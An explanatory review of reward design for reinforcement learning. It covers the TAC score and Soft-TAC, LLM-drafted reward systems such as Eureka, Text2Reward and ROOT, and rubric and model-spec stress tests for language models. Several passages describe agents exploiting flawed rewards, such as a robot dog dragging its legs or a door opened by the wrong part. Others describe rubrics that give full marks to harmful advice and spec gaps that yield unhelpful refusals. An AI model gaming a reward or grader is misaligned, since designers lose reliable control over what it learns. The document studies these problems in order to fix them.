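Other researchers had already found ways to compare reward functions without training a policy on each. Gleave and colleagues published a distance measure called EPIC in 2021, and Wulfe and colleagues published another in 2022. Both measures ignore differences due to potential-based shaping. But as Muslimani and colleagues point out, someone has to supply the true reward first, because both measure how far a draft is from it. Designers who write a proxy usually do so because they don't have the true reward.

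Distance measures are more useful to researchers, who often test methods on tasks with a known reward. Researchers can also use the TAC on these tasks, with the known reward replacing the person's judgements. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) does this to compare learned rewards with the rewards built into three simulated tasks. Its method scored between 0.60 and 0.72, and beat four others in two of the three tasks.

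Some other tests, such as those Knox and MacGlashan described in 2024, need no true reward but return only a yes or no. They can show that a draft is wrong but give little guidance during revision, because a draft that has gone from 30 disagreements to three still fails. The TAC would show that improvement. It also distinguishes between rewards that share the same best policy but rank other behaviour differently, which matters if the system has to learn while in use and will behave imperfectly for some time.

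### Choosing between two given rewards

Muslimani and colleagues had 11 practitioners choose the better of two Hungry-Thirsty rewards, both with and without the TAC. Without it, they chose correctly only 65% of the time. All 11 had done research in reinforcement learning. Before choosing, they read the rules, took a short quiz, played the game and studied the expert's ranking of 12 recordings.

When shown the TAC for each reward, they picked the better reward 93% of the time. When shown the TAC and a plot of how each reward's ranking differed from the expert's, they picked it 95% of the time. Both improvements were statistically significant. Average workload on a seven-point scale fell from 3.2 to 2.0 with the TAC and to 1.8 with the TAC and plot.

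The participants also took about half as long with the score, but this difference was not significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The measured time did not include ranking the recordings, which someone would have to do in a real project. Three participants made no mistakes without the score, and they were faster without it than with the score and plot.

Most participants (73%) liked the version with the plot best, and two liked the score alone least because it condensed too much. A designer can act on the plot because it shows which recordings the draft misjudges, while a score of 0.7 indicates only that the draft has faults.

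Muslimani and colleagues simulated the expert by ranking the recordings according to the number of steps the agent was not hungry, and then used the same number to decide which reward was better. This made the score look especially useful, because it carried reliable information about the right answer, which a real expert's ranking might not provide.

The choices were also easy with that information. Muslimani and colleagues trained agents on every reward with three algorithms and many settings. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the better reward averaged between 30 and 52 steps without hunger, while those trained on the other averaged fewer than two. The study shows that people can use an accurate score to avoid a useless reward. It provides much less evidence about how well they can choose between two drafts that both partly work.

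### Tuning eight weights

The Lunar Lander study that Muslimani and colleagues published in 2026 is closer to a designer's real work, since participants set the weights themselves. The eight features were progress towards the pad, changes in speed, tilt and leg contact, use of the side and main engines, crashes and safe landings. This time a real expert, one of the paper's authors, compared 148 pairs of clips without seeing any rewards or performance figures. The expert preferred the faster of two good landings, and preferred a quick crash to a long hover before an inevitable crash because the quick crash used less fuel.

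Six practitioners could check the TAC as they revised their weights, and five worked without it. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts in the TAC group and 20% in the other group. Workload was about 30% lower with the TAC (2.8 compared with 4.1). The average number of revisions was similar, at 44 with the TAC and 50 without it.

The paper's appendix lists every participant's result. It confirms that the control group had one success and four complete failures.

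| Group | Final TAC | Landings on the pad | Revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the score | 0.68 | 0% | 8 |
| Without the score | 0.61 | 0% | 21 |
| Without the score | 0.24 | 0% | 79 |
| Without the score | 0.41 | 0% | 54 |
| Without the score | 0.64 | 99% | 86 |
| With the score | 0.75 | 60% | 19 |
| With the score | 0.62 | 100% | 5 |
| With the score | 0.42 | 0% | 16 |
| With the score | 0.73 | 17% | 55 |
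| With the score | 0.76 | 100% | 80 |
| With the score | 0.81 | 99% | 89 |

The difference in landings has a p-value of 0.042 on a one-sided test, which tests only for an improvement. A two-sided test, which also tests whether the score does harm, would double this to about 0.083, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The same doubling would leave the workload result below the threshold, at 0.036. The group with the score also rated itself slightly more experienced in reward design (5.8 out of 7, compared with 5.0). That difference was not significant either, but 11 people are too few to rule it out as part of the explanation.

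We can also use the table to check roughly whether a higher TAC goes with a better reward. If we count 99% and 100% as equal, 39 pairs of participants had different landing rates, and the person with the higher TAC had the higher rate in 33 of them. In 30 of the 39 pairs, one person's agent never landed, and TAC ranked 28 of those pairs correctly. The other nine pairs come from the six people whose agents landed at least sometimes, and TAC ranked only five of those correctly. The score seems good at identifying drafts that fail completely but poor at ranking drafts that work.

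One reason may be that the TAC measures whether a reward ranks behaviour correctly, not whether an algorithm can learn from it. The participant whose agents landed 17% of the time had set every weight to zero except the one for a safe landing. This reward agreed well with the expert (its TAC was 0.73) but gave the agents no feedback during the descent. A designer still has to train a policy to find out whether a reward can be learned from.

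### Letting the computer set the weights

Forty-four revisions are a lot of work, so Muslimani and colleagues also tried to have a computer find weights with a high TAC. The TAC itself makes this difficult. It changes only when a pair switches order, so a small change to a weight usually leaves it exactly where it was, and a learning algorithm can't tell which way to go. Their replacement, Soft-TAC, changes smoothly:

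Soft-TAC = average over all pairs of y × tanh(α × ΔG)

Here y is 1 if the person preferred the first recording and −1 if they preferred the second. ΔG is the first recording's return minus the second's under the current weights. The tanh function maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. With α = 1, a difference of 0.1 that agrees with the person's preference contributes 0.1 to the average, a difference of 2 that agrees contributes 0.96, and a difference of 2 that disagrees contributes −0.96. As α grows, every pair's contribution approaches 1 or −1, and the formula becomes the TAC without ties.

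Researchers usually use a different objective, cross-entropy, to learn rewards from comparisons. Its penalty for a wrong prediction keeps growing as the prediction becomes more confident, so one wrong comparison can pull on the weights harder than several correct ones. Muslimani and colleagues show this with five comparisons, one of them wrong. Under cross-entropy, the wrong comparison pulled about four times as hard as each correct one, and the weight hardly moved. Under Soft-TAC, its pull faded almost to nothing, and the weight kept growing in the right direction.

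Mistaken answers provably don't change which reward is best under Soft-TAC, provided each answer is more likely to be right than wrong. The proof assumes unlimited data, a very large α, and a candidate reward that matches all the person's true preferences. The experiments used α = 1 and limited data, so they didn't meet these conditions. Soft-TAC also can't distinguish a mistaken answer from a sound preference that conflicts with most of the others. If only a few comparisons involve a rare danger, it may reduce their influence too.

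In Lunar Lander, rewards learned from the expert's 148 comparisons led to landings on the pad in 70% of attempts, about the same as the participants achieved with the score. Rewards learned with cross-entropy led to 50%, but with ten runs of each method the difference was not significant. The benchmark's hand-written reward led to 100%.

Soft-TAC had its clearest advantage in Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing game. Muslimani and colleagues used 1,429 comparisons of lap times to learn the weight for progress along the track and left the other weights as experts had set them. Soft-TAC produced a weight of about 7, compared with 0.5 for cross-entropy and 1 in the default reward. Agents trained with the Soft-TAC reward averaged 271 seconds for their best lap, compared with 278 for cross-entropy and 276 for the default. The Soft-TAC reward also produced the fastest agents on a second track that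 was not used in the comparisons. But the two learned rewards had almost the same TAC, 0.97 for Soft-TAC and 0.965 for cross-entropy, so a designer choosing by that score alone would have had little reason to prefer the better one.

Soft-TAC can also apply a designer's stated preferences more literally than the designer might like. In another experiment, the comparisons favoured aggressive driving, which the researchers identified by collisions, trips off the track and attempts to overtake. The resulting agents averaged 24 collisions, compared with 9 under the default reward, but they did not try to overtake more often or finish in higher positions.

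Learning the weights therefore leaves most of the decisions to the designer, who still has to choose the features, decide which weights to learn and within what limits, collect recordings, find a person to compare them, and judge the trained behaviour. With a weighted sum, the designer can at least read the learned weights and notice, for instance, that the collision penalty has almost disappeared. In two simulated robot tasks, Muslimani and colleagues replaced the features with a neural network, which has no such weights to read. For the one-legged robot Hopper, agents trained on the learned reward earned about 1,010 points on the task's own measure, compared with 2,540 for agents trained on the true reward.

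### Behaviour missing from the recordings

A reward can score a perfect 1 and still be dangerous. Suppose the designer of the driving reward raises the crash penalty from 50 to 100. The gamble then has an expected return of 9 − 10 = −1, below staying parked, so the reward orders all six pairs as the person does. But a car that crashes once in 20 trips has an expected return of 9.5 − 5 = 4.5, so the reward still ranks it above a parked car. Most people would object, but this doesn't affect the score because the person's ranking includes no car with that crash rate.

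Muslimani and colleagues recommend including the most varied behaviour possible. For their own study, they took recordings from partly trained agents that ranged from poor to good. However, they trained those agents on the task's known score, which the designer of a new task wouldn't have. To meet the condition about starting states, they also took all the recordings from a single layout, with food and water in neighbouring corners. In that layout, 25 of the 30 rewards that Booth and colleagues collected were valid. No recording showed the long walk between opposite corners, where P25's reward failed.

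They report that 12 recordings are nearly as good as 1,200. Across 54 reward functions, scores from 12 recordings had an average rank correlation of 0.83 with scores from 1,200. At that correlation, a designer comparing two reward functions would get a different ranking from the small set than from the large one roughly one time in 12. With 25 recordings, the correlation rose to 0.93. But both sets came from the same layout and the same kind of agent, so the comparison shows only that a small sample can represent how that kind of agent behaves in that layout.

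Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) ran a more demanding test in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*. They used the TAC to discard weak drafts before spending days training racing agents on them. An AI model that can interpret video supplied the preferences. They later checked how often the draft with the higher TAC had produced the agent that the model preferred. The predictions were comfortably better than guessing only with about 100 preferences or more. Their runs had collected ten preferences per round for at most four rounds, so they doubt that the filter helped much.

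This result is consistent with the one from Hungry-Thirsty. A full ranking of 12 recordings already contains 66 comparisons, and predicting how a trained agent will behave is harder than reproducing a score from a larger sample.

Muslimani and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about small samples. They report that the average TAC was about the same with 25 comparisons from the racing game as with 100. But the average over many random samples would stay the same even if each sample were very unreliable. A designer has only one sample, so the spread between samples matters more. If a reward truly agrees with a person on 80% of pairs, its TAC is 0.6. A score from 15 independent comparisons will typically be off by about 0.2, and a score from 100 by about 0.08. With few comparisons, a rise from 0.6 to 0.7 is therefore weak evidence that the reward has improved.

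The set of recordings can also grow over time. Ma and colleagues' system adds comparisons of the newly trained agents after every round, so if one draft leads to strange behaviour, later drafts have to rank that behaviour correctly. An edge-case search like He and Dragan's could supply recordings from environments the designer would not have thought of.

### Missing features and mistaken preferences

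Sometimes no choice of weights can match the person's ranking. A passenger may prefer the smoother of two drives, but a reward whose features cover only progress and collisions can't reflect that preference. The designer sees a score that won't rise above, say, 0.8, and can't tell from the score alone whether the cause is a missing feature, an inconsistent expert or poor weights. Muslimani and colleagues suggest that future versions should trace disagreements to particular features.

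In their experiment with timid driving, rewards with negative scores still improved the car's behaviour. They asked for rewards that would make a car keep its distance, and learned only the weights for overtaking and collisions. The learned rewards scored around −0.27, so they disagreed with the preferences more often than they agreed. Yet the agents averaged one collision each, compared with 4.4 under the default reward, and made fewer than half as many attempts to overtake. The method could not set either weight below zero, so it could stop rewarding overtaking but could not penalise it, which may explain part of the low score. A designer who rejected every draft with a negative score would have discarded rewards that produced much of the behaviour they wanted.

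Mistaken preferences can cause the opposite problem by giving a bad reward a good score. Muslimani and colleagues (2025) warn that the TAC may mislead designers if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person believes. If 10% of the person's comparisons are wrong, the true reward scores only 0.8, and a reward that reproduces some of the mistakes can score higher.

The hand-written Lunar Lander reward may be a good reward with a mediocre score. Agents trained on it landed on the pad every time, but its TAC was only 0.62, lower than the TAC of a control participant's reward whose agents never landed on the pad. The rewards learned with Soft-TAC scored between 0.81 and 0.88, but their agents landed on the pad 70% of the time. The expert also cared about speed and fuel, so some of the disagreement between TAC and the landing rate may reflect preferences that the landing rate doesn't measure.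 But a designer who kept revising the hand-written reward to raise its TAC could have ended up with a craft that missed the pad more often.

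## Having a language model draft the reward for a person to correct

Soft-TAC can set the weights of a reward, but someone still has to choose the features and write the code that measures them. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can do both by reading a description of the task and writing the reward function as a short program. Two papers built this into a full design loop. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used a computer to search for the reward that led to the highest score on a task. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) had a person watch the trained robot and describe what was wrong.

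### The loop, step by step

Both systems start from two pieces of text. One is an instruction, such as "open the cabinet door". The other describes the environment in code, including the variables that record where the robot and the objects are. Eureka takes this from the simulator's source code, leaving out any existing reward. Text2Reward uses a shorter summary prepared by an expert. The loop then runs as follows:

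1. The language model writes one or more reward functions in Python.
2. The computer runs the code to find drafts that crash. Text2Reward returns the error messages to the model for repair, which cut the error rate from 10% to almost zero.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on each working draft.
4. The language model receives feedback on the policy, either as numbers or as a person's comments.
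5. The model revises the reward, and the loop returns to step 2.

Eureka produces 16 drafts per round for five rounds. After each round, it keeps the draft whose policy scored highest on the task's own measure, such as how often a robot hand completes a movement. It also gives the model a log of how each term in the reward changed during training. For example, if the log shows that a penalty for spinning too fast stayed near zero and so had little effect, the model can rewrite that term. When Ma, Liang and colleagues gave the model only the score, average performance on nine tasks fell by 28.6%.

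In Text2Reward, the person sees a video of the policy and its learning curve but not the code. They say in ordinary words what should change, so they don't need to know how to program.

### Searching against a known score

Ma, Liang and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated robot tasks, using GPT-4 as the language model. Each task came with a measure of success and a reward function written by the researchers who had designed it. Ma, Liang and colleagues report that Eureka outperformed these experts on 83% of the tasks. That figure seems to include ties, because in the detailed results Eureka matched or beat the expert reward on 24 of the 29 tasks (all nine in one benchmark and 15 of 20 in the other).

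The average improvement was 52% on a scale that compares each reward with training directly on the measure of success:

normalised score = (Eureka − direct) / |expert − direct|

If direct training scores 2, the expert's reward 6 and Eureka's reward 8, the normalised score is (8 − 2)/(6 − 2) = 1.5, which means Eureka's gain over direct training is 50% larger than the expert's.

Eureka made many more attempts than went into the experts' rewards. It ran five searches per task, each with 80 drafts, and used the best result. But the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for the experts' rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage.

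These results show that a language model can search for rewards that raise a known score. Because the benchmark already defined the goal, they don't show that the model can help someone find out what they want. Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) argue in *REvolve* that a designer who could write a good measure of success could write a good reward just as easily.

That objection goes too far for some tasks. "The door is open at the end" is easy to write and may capture the goal, but it may be too sparse a reward to learn from. A search like Eureka's can then add shaping rewards, and the designer can check the result against a measure they trust. The objection is stronger for tasks like driving well, where nobody has a complete measure. Even published measures can be poor, as when the humanoids earned high rewards for rocking in place.

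### A draft that leaves something out

Xie and colleagues give the example of someone who asks a robot to open a cabinet without saying how. The robot could pull the handle or the edge of the door, and pulling the edge is more likely to damage the furniture and the robot.

An invented example shows how a reasonable draft could go wrong. Suppose the language model drafts a reward that gives 1 for every step the door is open and subtracts the gripper's distance from the door in metres. Each attempt lasts 100 steps, the gripper starts a metre away, and rewards are not discounted. The handle takes longer to reach because the robot must line up its grip.

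| Behaviour | Steps to reach the door | Steps to open it | Steps with the door open | Distance penalty | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling the edge | 20 | 10 | 70 | 10 | 60 |
| Pulling the handle | 30 | 10 | 60 | 15 | 45 |

The trained robot pulls the edge of the door. The task is scored by whether the door is open at the end, so this behaviour and the intended one both get full marks, and an automatic search gets no signal to change the draft reward. The training log also looks normal, since the robot reaches the door and the door opens.

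Comparing videos would reveal the problem only if another draft produced a robot that used the handle. If one draft in ten did so, a batch of 16 would include at least one about 81% of the time, and a batch of six about 47% of the time. Otherwise, every video would show a robot pulling the edge, and the person could only choose the one that did it most neatly.

A person can comment after watching just one video. The person says "use the handle", and the model might change the reward to measure the gripper's distance from the handle instead of from the door. If the robot had been pulling a corner half a metre from the handle, the return for pulling the corner falls from 60 to 15, below the 45 for pulling the handle. But if the robot had been gripping the edge 10 centimetres from the handle, pulling the edge still returns 51, more than pulling the handle. The person named the missing feature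 but not how much weight it needed, so they have to watch the next video as well.

Some omissions from the reward would not show up in any of these videos. Suppose the owner keeps wine glasses in the cabinet, but the simulated cabinet is empty. A violent pull then looks harmless, so nobody thinks to comment on it. Someone would first have to put glasses in the simulation. A search like He and Dragan's could propose such an environment if the development set contained it, but the drafting systems don't include such a search.

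### Correcting drafts in words

The Text2Reward team wrote the comments in its own tests, without seeing the code. In one task, stacking one cube on another, the team took three drafts the model wrote with a verified reward from another task as an example and three it wrote without one, then gave two rounds of comments. With the example, the comments raised the success rate from zero to almost 100%. Without it, the first drafts were worse and the comments helped less.

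In the other test, the instruction was to make Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, lie down. The robot lay down the wrong way up. After a person commented on which way its body should face, the model rewrote the reward, and the robot lay down correctly once it was trained on the new version. Elsewhere in the paper, Xie and colleagues report a 98% success rate for the same instruction, based on their own judgement of 100 attempts. A robot can apparently satisfy an instruction almost every time without doing what a particular user had in mind.

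This example clearly shows a comment correcting a reward that missed an unstated preference. But the researchers were both the users and the judges, so the test doesn't show how often outsiders would notice such a problem or describe it well enough for the model to fix it.

In a similar test of Eureka, Ma, Liang and colleagues taught a simulated humanoid to run, replacing the automatic log with written comments in everyday language. The model wrote one draft per round. Twenty students who were not involved in the research then watched two videos in random order, one of this humanoid and one of the humanoid from the best automatic search, which had used forward speed as its measure. A large majority preferred the humanoid trained with comments, although it ran a little slower. Ma, Liang and colleagues also judged its gait safer and more stable, as the comments had requested.

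Fewer students preferred the behaviour from the reward that did better on speed, which supports the distinction between raising a score and meeting an aim. However, all 20 students judged the same pair of videos, so the study tests only one result of the commenting method. The students also hadn't written the comments, so their votes show that they liked the behaviour, but not that the method helped them express their own aims.

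### Choosing between videos

In REvolve, human evaluators watch two clips of 30 to 40 seconds and pick the better one or call a tie. They also tick boxes for aspects of the behaviour that they liked or thought needed work. Hazra and colleagues tried the method on driving, humanoid running and opening a door with a robot hand.

The software converts the choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. In the standard version, the chance that A beats B is

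P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

so a lead of 200 points means a 76% chance of winning. This has the same form as the designer model for a choice between two options, with the ratings in place of true returns.

GPT-4 then creates new rewards by changing one term of a highly rated draft or by combining the best terms of two drafts. REvolve keeps several separate groups of rewards and adds a new reward to a group if its rating is at least the group's average. Eureka builds only on the best draft of each round, so it may discard a weaker draft that contains a useful idea.

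Hazra and colleagues report that the resulting agents outperformed those from earlier methods in all three settings. Because people's judgements guide the search, this result reflects human aims more directly than a benchmark score does. But combining several people's choices into one rating gives the group's overall preference, so if some evaluators like cautious driving and others brisk driving, the winning reward may suit neither group especially well.

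*ICPL* (2024), short for in-context preference learning, uses a simpler form of comparison. The language model writes several rewards, and the system trains an agent on each and records a video of it. The videos are ranked, and the model receives the rewards behind the best and worst ones, along with their training records and the differences from earlier good rewards. AED uses a similar process to find rewards for agents that cause accidents.

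Naming the best and worst of six videos has 30 possible answers, so it can convey up to 4.9 bits, compared with one bit for a choice between two. But the model has to infer why the person liked one video and disliked the other. If the best driver was both smoother and slower than the worst, the choice alone doesn't show which difference mattered, but the person can indicate it by writing a comment or ticking a box.

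### Newer systems mostly search without the person

Several systems from 2025 and 2026 try to make the search cheaper or more reliable and no longer ask a person for feedback. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*, reduce the number of policies that the computer has to train. Their system gives each reward term an uncertainty score:

U(term) = 1 − (number of drafts with a nearly identical term) / (number of drafts)

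Suppose the model writes 16 drafts for the cabinet task. If 14 measure the distance to the door and two mention the handle, the distance term scores 0.125 and the handle term scores 0.875. The system removes redundant drafts before training and spends more effort on drafts with unusual terms. It sets the weights with Bayesian optimisation, a numerical method that uses the results so far to choose which values to try next. Yang and colleagues report better rewards and less computation than earlier methods across 35 tasks.

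An unusual term might be a good reason to ask the person a question, such as whether the robot should use the handle. Yang and colleagues instead use it to decide how to allocate simulation time. Their score also measures only how much the language model's drafts agree with each other, so if all 16 omit the handle, the omission doesn't produce any uncertainty.

RF-Agent, another recent system, arranges its drafts in a tree and chooses which branch to extend with a search method used in game-playing programs. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLREF*, argue that systems like RF-Agent and Eureka still rewrite whole programs and so lose good parts. MLREF keeps a pool of named reward terms, called modules, each with a description of its purpose. In each round, the language model can add, delete, modify or rewrite modules, and the system then builds each reward as a weighted sum of them. If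 every new version performs much worse than the best so far, MLREF returns to the previous pool.

On 17 tasks, MLREF outperformed strong baselines by 25.2% in locomotion and 6.6% in manipulation. A list of named modules could also help a person notice a missing concern, though Liu and colleagues did not test this.

MLREF weights each reward module by combining the language model's assessment of it with the correlation between the module's reward and task performance during training. This search against a known score can work against an unstated aim. For example, a module that rewards the robot for using the cabinet's handle may slow the robot down without raising the measured success rate. The module's reward would then have a low or negative correlation with performance, and MLREF would tend to reduce its weight, even if the cabinet's owner wanted the robot to use the handle.

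Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, remove the need for a known score by having language models write the measure of success too. Their system, LEARN-Opt, performed as well as Eureka or better in their experiments. But the models write both the reward and the measure from the same task description, so a concern that the person left out can easily be missing from both. They also found that the average draft fails, so a user has to repeat the search to find a good one.

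### Letting a video model watch the robot

*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) returns to judging the behaviour itself, but uses an AI model that can interpret video to do it. ROOT stores every draft with its policy, its training results and a description of what the robot did. One language model proposes a change, a second has to find at least one flaw in the proposal, and a third decides which earlier draft to revise and how. ROOT keeps failed drafts so that it can learn from them.

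The seven test tasks included making the robot dog Unitree Go2 trot and making Ant crawl sideways like a crab. After the search, three video models that had not guided it rated the behaviour from 1 to 5. ROOT averaged 4.14, compared with 3.56 for the best earlier method. Sadikoglu and colleagues also measured the movement in the simulator. The results for two tasks show how much the kinds of judgement can differ:

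| Method | Trot: rating | Trot: measured accuracy | Crab crawl: rating | Crab crawl: measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language to Rewards | 4.61 | 9.8% | 3.67 | 32.3% |
| Text2Reward | 4.50 | 78.1% | 2.72 | 65.2% |
| Eureka | 4.67 | 79.6% | 2.56 | 1.8% |
| ROOT | 4.67 | 86.8% | 4.44 | 47.7% |

Language to Rewards, an earlier method that fills in templates, got nearly the same rating for its trot as ROOT, although its accuracy was much lower. Part of the gap may arise because the accuracy measure multiplies scores for staying upright, speed, leg coordination and smoothness, so a dog that trots properly at the wrong speed can score very low. Still, Sadikoglu and colleagues conclude from similar cases that ratings by video models alone can't establish correct coordination.

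Human raters compared ROOT with the earlier methods on three of the tasks and, excluding ties, preferred ROOT in 51% to 63% of comparisons, depending on the task. Sadikoglu and colleagues don't give the number of raters or comparisons. With 100 comparisons, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points, so 51% would be indistinguishable from an even split. The raters rightly judged the videos by how well they matched the requested behaviour. But the researchers had written the requests, some of them in detail, so the study tests whether ROOT can follow a description but doesn't show whether it can discover what the description omits.

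Keeping a record of past attempts seems to help a great deal. On three of the harder tasks, removing it lowered the average rating from 3.98 to 2.80 and accuracy from 51% to 11%. Removing the video feedback as well lowered them to 1.84 and 2%. The reported variation comes from testing the selected policy three times, not from repeating the whole search. If searches vary as much as Cardenoso and Caarls found, some of these differences could be due to luck.

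### What the person does in each system

The systems differ most in who or what decides that a draft is good:

| The person's part | System | What guides the revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Describes the task | Eureka, MLREF | The task's known score |
| Describes the task | LEARN-Opt | A measure written by language models |
| Describes the task | ROOT | A video model's view of the behaviour |
| Ranks or compares videos | ICPL, REvolve | Preferences between the behaviours on offer |
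| Comments in words | Text2Reward, a variant of Eureka | The person's reaction to a video |
| Writes the first draft in code | Another variant of Eureka | The task's known score |

In the last variant, the language model revises a reward that a person has written. On a selection of the robot-hand tasks, the revised reward gave better results than either the person's reward or Eureka alone, even when the person's reward was poor. Ma, Liang and colleagues suggest that people usually know which variables matter but are less good at combining them into a reward. P25's reward for Hungry-Thirsty is an example.

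None of these systems has a person edit the model's code as a regular step, though anyone who can read Python could do so. Reading the code is not a reliable check, because practitioners often misjudged even the short rewards for Hungry-Thirsty, and generated programs are often longer. A missing term is also harder to notice than a wrong one, and a reader may be drawn towards what the draft already contains.

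A direct test of whether drafting helps people work out an aim would start with users who had not fully written down their aim. The researchers would have them correct a language model's drafts, then ask whether the final behaviour suited them in new situations, and compare the result with what they would have designed alone. The comment studies in Eureka and Text2Reward come closest in method, but neither had independent users correct the drafts and judge the outcome.

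### When a draft rewards the wrong behaviour

Sadikoglu and colleagues describe how a robot could exploit a drafted reward. A robot dog told to trot might pull itself along with its front legs and drag its hind legs, and still earn a high reward for moving forward. They give this as an illustration and did not measure it.

Xie and colleagues report a milder case from an actual experiment. For a door-opening task, the language model left out the last stage of the expert's reward, which was to hold the door steady. The policy then learned more easily and finished the task in a slightly different way. Xie and colleagues list this among the cases where the draft did better than the expert's reward. But if the user wanted the door held steady, the draft sped up learning by leaving out part of what the user wanted.

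Automatic selection catches an exploit only if the exploit lowers the score used for selection. A draft that produces a dog that drags its legs and falls over will lose to other drafts, but one that produces a dog that moves at the right speed while dragging its legs may win if the score measures only speed. A person would probably notice the legs immediately. Video models are less dependable at this, and ROOT instructs its language models to trust the simulator's measurements over the description of the video when the two conflict.

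### Waiting for training

People who use these systems can't see what a revision did until a new policy finishes training. With Text2Reward, training took about half an hour per task in one benchmark and between half an hour and ten hours in another. A full Eureka search took less than a day on a machine with eight high-end graphics processors, or less than five hours per round.

Those training times are too long for designers to adjust the weights as often as they do when left to themselves. The Lunar Lander participants who could see the TAC revised their weights 44 times on average. Training for half an hour after each revision would take 22 hours in total, and training for ten hours after each would take more than 18 days.

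Watching the results also takes time. Comparing every pair of 16 policies requires 120 comparisons. If each comparison shows two 35-second clips one after the other, a person would need about two hours and 20 minutes per round. Elo ratings can be calculated from fewer comparisons, but they are then less certain.

Screening drafts before training, with the TAC or Yang and colleagues' method, can save some computing time. Xie and colleagues suggest also checking the meaning of the code at that stage. But the person still has to wait for a policy to be trained to see what behavior a new draft leads to.

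## Finding gaps in the written rules used to train language models

Developers often derive the rewards for training language models from text. Some use a rubric, which is a list of points for marking an answer. Others use a constitution or model specification, which is a longer document about how the model should behave. The people who write this text are in the designer's position, with the text as their proxy and conversations as the environments. Like Alice's reward, a rule may work in every conversation they thought of but fail in one they didn't.

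### From written rules to a reward

A program can check whether a sum is correct, but it can't easily check whether medical advice is clear and safe. Rubrics extend reinforcement learning to tasks of this kind, according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey. A grading model, usually another language model, decides which items an answer meets. In a simple version, the reward is the weighted share of items met:

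reward = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of item i, and sᵢ is 1 if the answer meets that item and 0 if not. The items correspond to the features in a robot's reward function.

In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model drafts the rubric items for each question, guided by a reference answer. It labels each item as essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a common mistake or omission).

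Suppose someone asks what to do after swallowing too many tablets, and the rubric has three items: tell them to call a poison line (weight 5), ask which medicine it was (weight 3) and be brief (weight 1). An answer that does only the first and last scores 6/9, or 0.67. An answer that does all three but also wrongly advises the person to make themselves vomit scores 9/9, or 1. The rubric would penalize the bad advice only if someone had thought to include a pitfall item for it.

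*Autorubric* (2026) describes training a small Qwen model on such a reward. The experiment used 402 prompts with about seven expert-written items each. On 81 prompts held back from training, the number of answers that met every item rose from 21 to 30. The model improved most on items about style, phrasing and format, but still failed some about content and facts. The average score in training fell after the third of five passes through the data. All these figures come from scoring answers against the rubric, so they can't show whether the rubric is missing an item.

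A specification has to be converted into a reward. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic's Constitutional AI method does this. A model judges which of two answers better follows a randomly chosen principle, and these judgements then train the final model. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) instead turns the constitution of Anthropic's Claude models into separately scored items with adjustable weights. For some items, the grader asks the question again without the user's stated opinion and checks whether the substance of the answer changes.

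### Requests that set two principles against each other

Most rules seem clear until two of them apply at once. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues generated such cases in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025). They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that earlier research had found in Claude's conversations, then had language models write a user request for each pair.

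In one request, task adherence conflicts with business optimisation. A manager who has to address the board in 30 minutes asks for a paragraph, without caveats, saying that moving to the cloud will definitely halve the company's IT costs. A model can't fully follow this instruction and also protect the company from a bad decision.

The first requests were often too mild to force a choice, so the researchers wrote two more versions of each, in which the user leans towards one value or the other. They split the writing among three models to add variety. After removing refusals and incomplete attempts, they had more than 410,000 requests, including about 300,000 that differed enough to make models behave differently.

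Twelve leading models then answered: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, and one each from Google and xAI. To score the answers, the researchers had Claude 4 Opus write a range of possible responses to each request, from 0 for strongly opposing a value to 6 for strongly favouring it. They matched each real answer to the closest point on this range, because asking a model directly for a number often gives unreliable scores. The disagreement on a request is

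D = the larger of SD(scores for value 1) and SD(scores for value 2)

where SD is the standard deviation across models. If five models score 6, 6, 5, 2 and 1 for task adherence on the cloud request, the SD is about 2.1. If they score 4, 4, 4, 3 and 3, it is about 0.5. The researchers kept requests with D of at least 1.5, which is possible only if two models are at least three points apart.

More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement across most of the models. After removing near-duplicates, the researchers had 43,960 requests on which the full set of twelve models disagreed and 26,295 on which OpenAI's five disagreed.

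### How well disagreement locates faulty text

OpenAI's models are useful for this test because they share a published specification, the Model Spec. Zhang and colleagues gave the whole document to three judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and asked whether each answer complied. In the table, an answer fails if most judges called it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| Sample of 1,000 requests | At least one OpenAI model fails | All five fail |
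|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's five | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The last column matters most because, if five very different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that follows them. An author looking for such cases would have to read about 90 random requests to find one, but only about 20 requests on which OpenAI's models disagreed. Such cases made up 9.7% of the requests with the most disagreement and 0.7% of those with the least.

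However, failures of every kind became more common in these samples. Among requests where at least one model failed, all five failed in 4.6% of the random sample and 6.2% of the sample that divided OpenAI's models. Some of the increase may therefore come from requests that are hard to answer well. Zhang and colleagues found real faults when they read examples, but they don't report what share of the flagged requests involved faulty text.

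The clearest example is a contradiction in the specification. When a user asks for information that could be dangerous but also has legitimate research uses, answering may break a safety rule, and refusing breaks the instruction to assume the user's best intentions. In another example, the specification is not detailed enough. When someone in danger asks how to build self-defence tools, every OpenAI model declines to explain how to make a gun. Some suggest safer ways to protect oneself and others offer nothing, yet the judges pass them all. The specification therefore provides no basis for training models to prefer the more helpful refusal.

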